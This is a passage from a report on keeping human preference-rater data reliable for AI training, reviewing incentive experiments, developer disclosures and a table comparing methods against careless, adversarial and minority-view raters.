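Both methods in effect give each rater a reputation score, but the buyer normally calculates it after the work is finished, does not tell raters about it, and does not base their pay on it. The scores can improve the final labels, but they give raters no reason to read more carefully. However, raters also have no reason to change their answers to raise a score, and those with unpopular views lose influence over the labels but no money.

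Paying raters according to these estimates would add an incentive but could also encourage them to side with the majority.

### Do incentives improve people's work?

In 2009, Mason and Watts tested the effect of pay in two experiments on Mechanical Turk. Workers put traffic photographs in order in one and solved word puzzles in the other. People did more work when the pay was higher, but not better work. Those who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so the higher rate didn't motivate them any further. The payment scheme made more difference than the rate, as a quota, which pays only for a completed set, produced better work for less money than paying for each piece.

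*Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared social and financial incentive schemes on a content-analysis task, which is closer to rating. Most schemes had weak effects. Workers were more accurate when the researchers asked them to think about their peers' answers in advance and tied money to the result. Workers in India did worse than American workers under every scheme, which suggests that recruitment matters too, though the gap may reflect language or familiarity with the material.

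*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) offers one reason for the weak results. Of the 14 schemes that Shaw and colleagues tested, four tied pay to performance, and the bonus was only three cents on top of 30. Only one of these four clearly beat the control group, and it penalized workers for disagreeing with others. That resembles slashing by consensus, but the task was content analysis. On preference labels, the same penalty could raise agreement without getting workers to read the responses.

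Ho and colleagues then tested larger bonuses on four tasks. Base pay was 50 cents, and workers could earn another dollar for good work.

| Task | Workers in the experiment | Effect of the accuracy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Find 20 typos in an article | 1,000 | 1.3 more typos found |
| Spot differences in 20 pairs of images | 800 | More correct answers than under any other payment |
| Transcribe handwriting | 220 | No clear gain; accuracy was already 95.2% |
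| Transcribe accented speech | 400 | No clear gain; accuracy was 75.4% without a bonus |

The bonus helped on the tasks where people who spent longer did better. On the typo task, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more typos found. Time made no clear difference on the transcription tasks, perhaps because people either could make out a word or couldn't. Ho and colleagues suggest running a small pilot at a fixed rate and checking whether slower workers do better before offering a bonus.

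Bonus size also mattered. Five cents had no visible effect on the typo task, while each additional dollar was associated with about 1.4 more typos found. A bonus for finding 75% of the typos that other workers found improved the work, but raising the target to 100% did not clearly help. Some people may have given up because they thought the target was out of reach. Raters with unpopular views could give up on a bonus for agreement for the same reason.

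Giving every worker the extra dollar raised the number of typos found as much as the accuracy bonus did, which seems to contradict Mason and Watts. Ho and colleagues think their workers feared that poor work would be rejected, and so worked harder when they had more pay to lose. But total pay was $1.50 per worker with the unconditional dollar, compared with an average of 97 cents with the accuracy bonus.

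One experiment tested the effect of the fear of rejection by promising some workers their base pay as long as they found at least one typo. When no bonus was offered, these workers found 1.5 fewer typos than workers who faced the usual risk of rejection. The threat of rejection had about as much effect as a $1 bonus. However, a rejection both denies a worker pay and lowers their approval rate, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The promise may also have led workers to think that one typo was enough.

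An experiment that gave Mechanical Turk workers questions from a standard IQ test provides somewhat more direct evidence on reputation. Crowds performed better when wrong answers could lower workers' reputation scores, and both very low and very high pay led to worse results. IQ questions have correct answers, so workers could learn something about their accuracy from a drop in their score.

Repeated labels may still be a better use of money than bonuses. The accuracy bonus added 47 cents to the cost of proofreading, almost enough to hire a second person. If one proofreader finds 10 of the 20 typos, the bonus would raise that to about 11. Two proofreaders who each find half the typos independently would find about 15 between them. In practice they would find fewer, because both would tend to miss the hardest ones.

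### A test on preference labels

Liu and colleagues' 2025 experiment comparing two kinds of attention check also used a bonus. Each of the 90 raters labeled nine pairs, two of which were checks, and could earn a bonus of half their base pay by getting both checks right. Among raters whose checks were gold questions, those who passed were 92.2% accurate on the other seven pairs, compared with 81.1% for those who failed. Among raters whose checks simply told them which answer to choose, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%.

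Every rater could earn the bonus, so the experiment doesn't show whether it made anyone more careful. The task also had unusually clear answers, because Liu and colleagues asked which response was safer and picked pairs on which a reward model was confident. A test of the incentive would need a group with no bonus, and a test of reputation would have to let a rater's score affect later work.

Ho and colleagues recommend a pilot that compares accuracy with the time people spend, but this is hard to do with preference labels because there is no accuracy to measure. A platform could instead check whether slower raters do better on repeated pairs, or on pairs from a strong and a weak model. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), which covers incentives in studies of people making decisions with AI, also recommends piloting bonuses and warns that large bonuses alone may not improve the work.

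### What developers disclose

Developers publish little about how they control the quality of preference data. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Practices at the companies with the most popular models are even harder to study.

*Decoding Alignment* (2025) reviews what Meta disclosed about its language model Llama 2. Meta screened labelers on reading and writing, on their understanding of its guidelines, and on whether their judgments fitted its quality criteria and its rules for sensitive topics. These tests were described for people who write or grade example answers, and it is unclear whether Meta also used them for preference raters. Later reports on the Llama models don't clarify this. If a company screens preference raters for agreement with its rules, it may exclude some honest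 raters with minority views before they label anything.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes NVIDIA's process for public preference data in more detail. Three to five people independently labeled each sample and gave a reason in one or two sentences. Annotators for specialist subsets, such as code, had to meet stricter entry requirements. The guidelines told annotators to penalize answers in the wrong language and to check code for sufficient comments. Rules like these make part of a preference label checkable, so raters should agree more often and a penalty would fall on fewer honest people.

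For the Meta dataset, the researchers audited more than 1,000 conversations and, in the main phase, asked for written reasons on 28% of labels. Reasons take time to write, which may discourage quick guessing, but a rater can have an AI model write them.

These documents describe tests, removals, audits and repeated labels rather than deposits or point scores, possibly in part because most buyers deal with a vendor and not with individual raters. Lambert writes that some data companies have failed to deliver what they had agreed to until the customer threatened legal or financial action. A contract gives the vendor something to lose, but the vendor decides how to manage its raters, usually out of public view.

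### The methods side by side

In the table, "measured" means the evidence comes from real people, "model" means someone proved or calculated the result from stated assumptions, and "argued" means the result rests on reasoning alone. Of the measured results on careless raters, only the one for gold questions comes from preference labels.

| Method | Careless raters | Influence-seeking raters | Adversarial raters | Honest minorities | Cost |
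|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry tests and training | Many fail at the start, but the rest can slack later (argued) | Pass (argued) | Pass (argued) | May fail tests of the company's views (argued) | Low (argued) |
| Approval-rate cutoff | 3% above the cutoff failed an attention check, 34% below it (measured) | Pass if mostly honest (argued) | Pass after honest preparation (argued) | May lose access (argued) | Low (argued) |
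| Gold questions | Those who failed were 81% accurate on other pairs, those who passed 92% (measured) | Can misreport on close pairs (argued) | Can misreport on close pairs (argued) | Safe if nearly everyone agrees on the answers (argued) | About 9% of training tasks in one dataset (measured) |
| Expert review | Detection takes 100–500 checks per rater on three of four datasets (model) | Hard to detect on close pairs (model) | Hard to detect on close pairs (model) | Fail when they disagree with the expert (model) | High (argued) |
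| Repeated pairs | Guessers fail, but those who follow a shortcut pass (model) | Pass (argued) | Pass (argued) | Safe if consistent (model) | About 50–530 extra labels per rater (model) |
| Majority of three | Random errors mostly cancel out (model) | Lose alone, win as a large group (model) | Lose alone, win as a large group (model) | Lose most votes (model) | Three times the labels (model) |
| Dawid-Skene or Crowd-BT | Guessers lose weight (model) | Lose weight only if they misreport often (argued) | A lone saboteur's reversed labels become useful (model) | Lose weight, or have their labels read backwards (model) | Overlapping labels (argued) |
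| Accuracy bonus | Found 1.3 more typos out of 20, but transcribed no better (measured) | Little effect (argued) | Little effect (argued) | May lose the bonus (argued) | 47 cents on a 50-cent task (measured) |
| Peer prediction | Honesty is an equilibrium (model), but players coordinated on false reports (measured) | No protection (argued) | No protection (argued) | May earn more by misreporting (argued) | Peers' labels and payments (argued) |
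| Weights scored on later outcomes | Lose influence (model) | Do best by being honest if they want only weight (model) | Can build up weight and then misuse it (argued) | Lose influence unless they predict the majority (argued) | Several raters per pair and a known outcome (argued) |
| Deposits | Stop guessing if the stake is large enough (model) | Some will pay to have their say (argued) | A sponsor can cover the loss (argued) | Lose $7.01 per test, against $1.22 for common views (model) | Higher pay to keep careful raters (model) |
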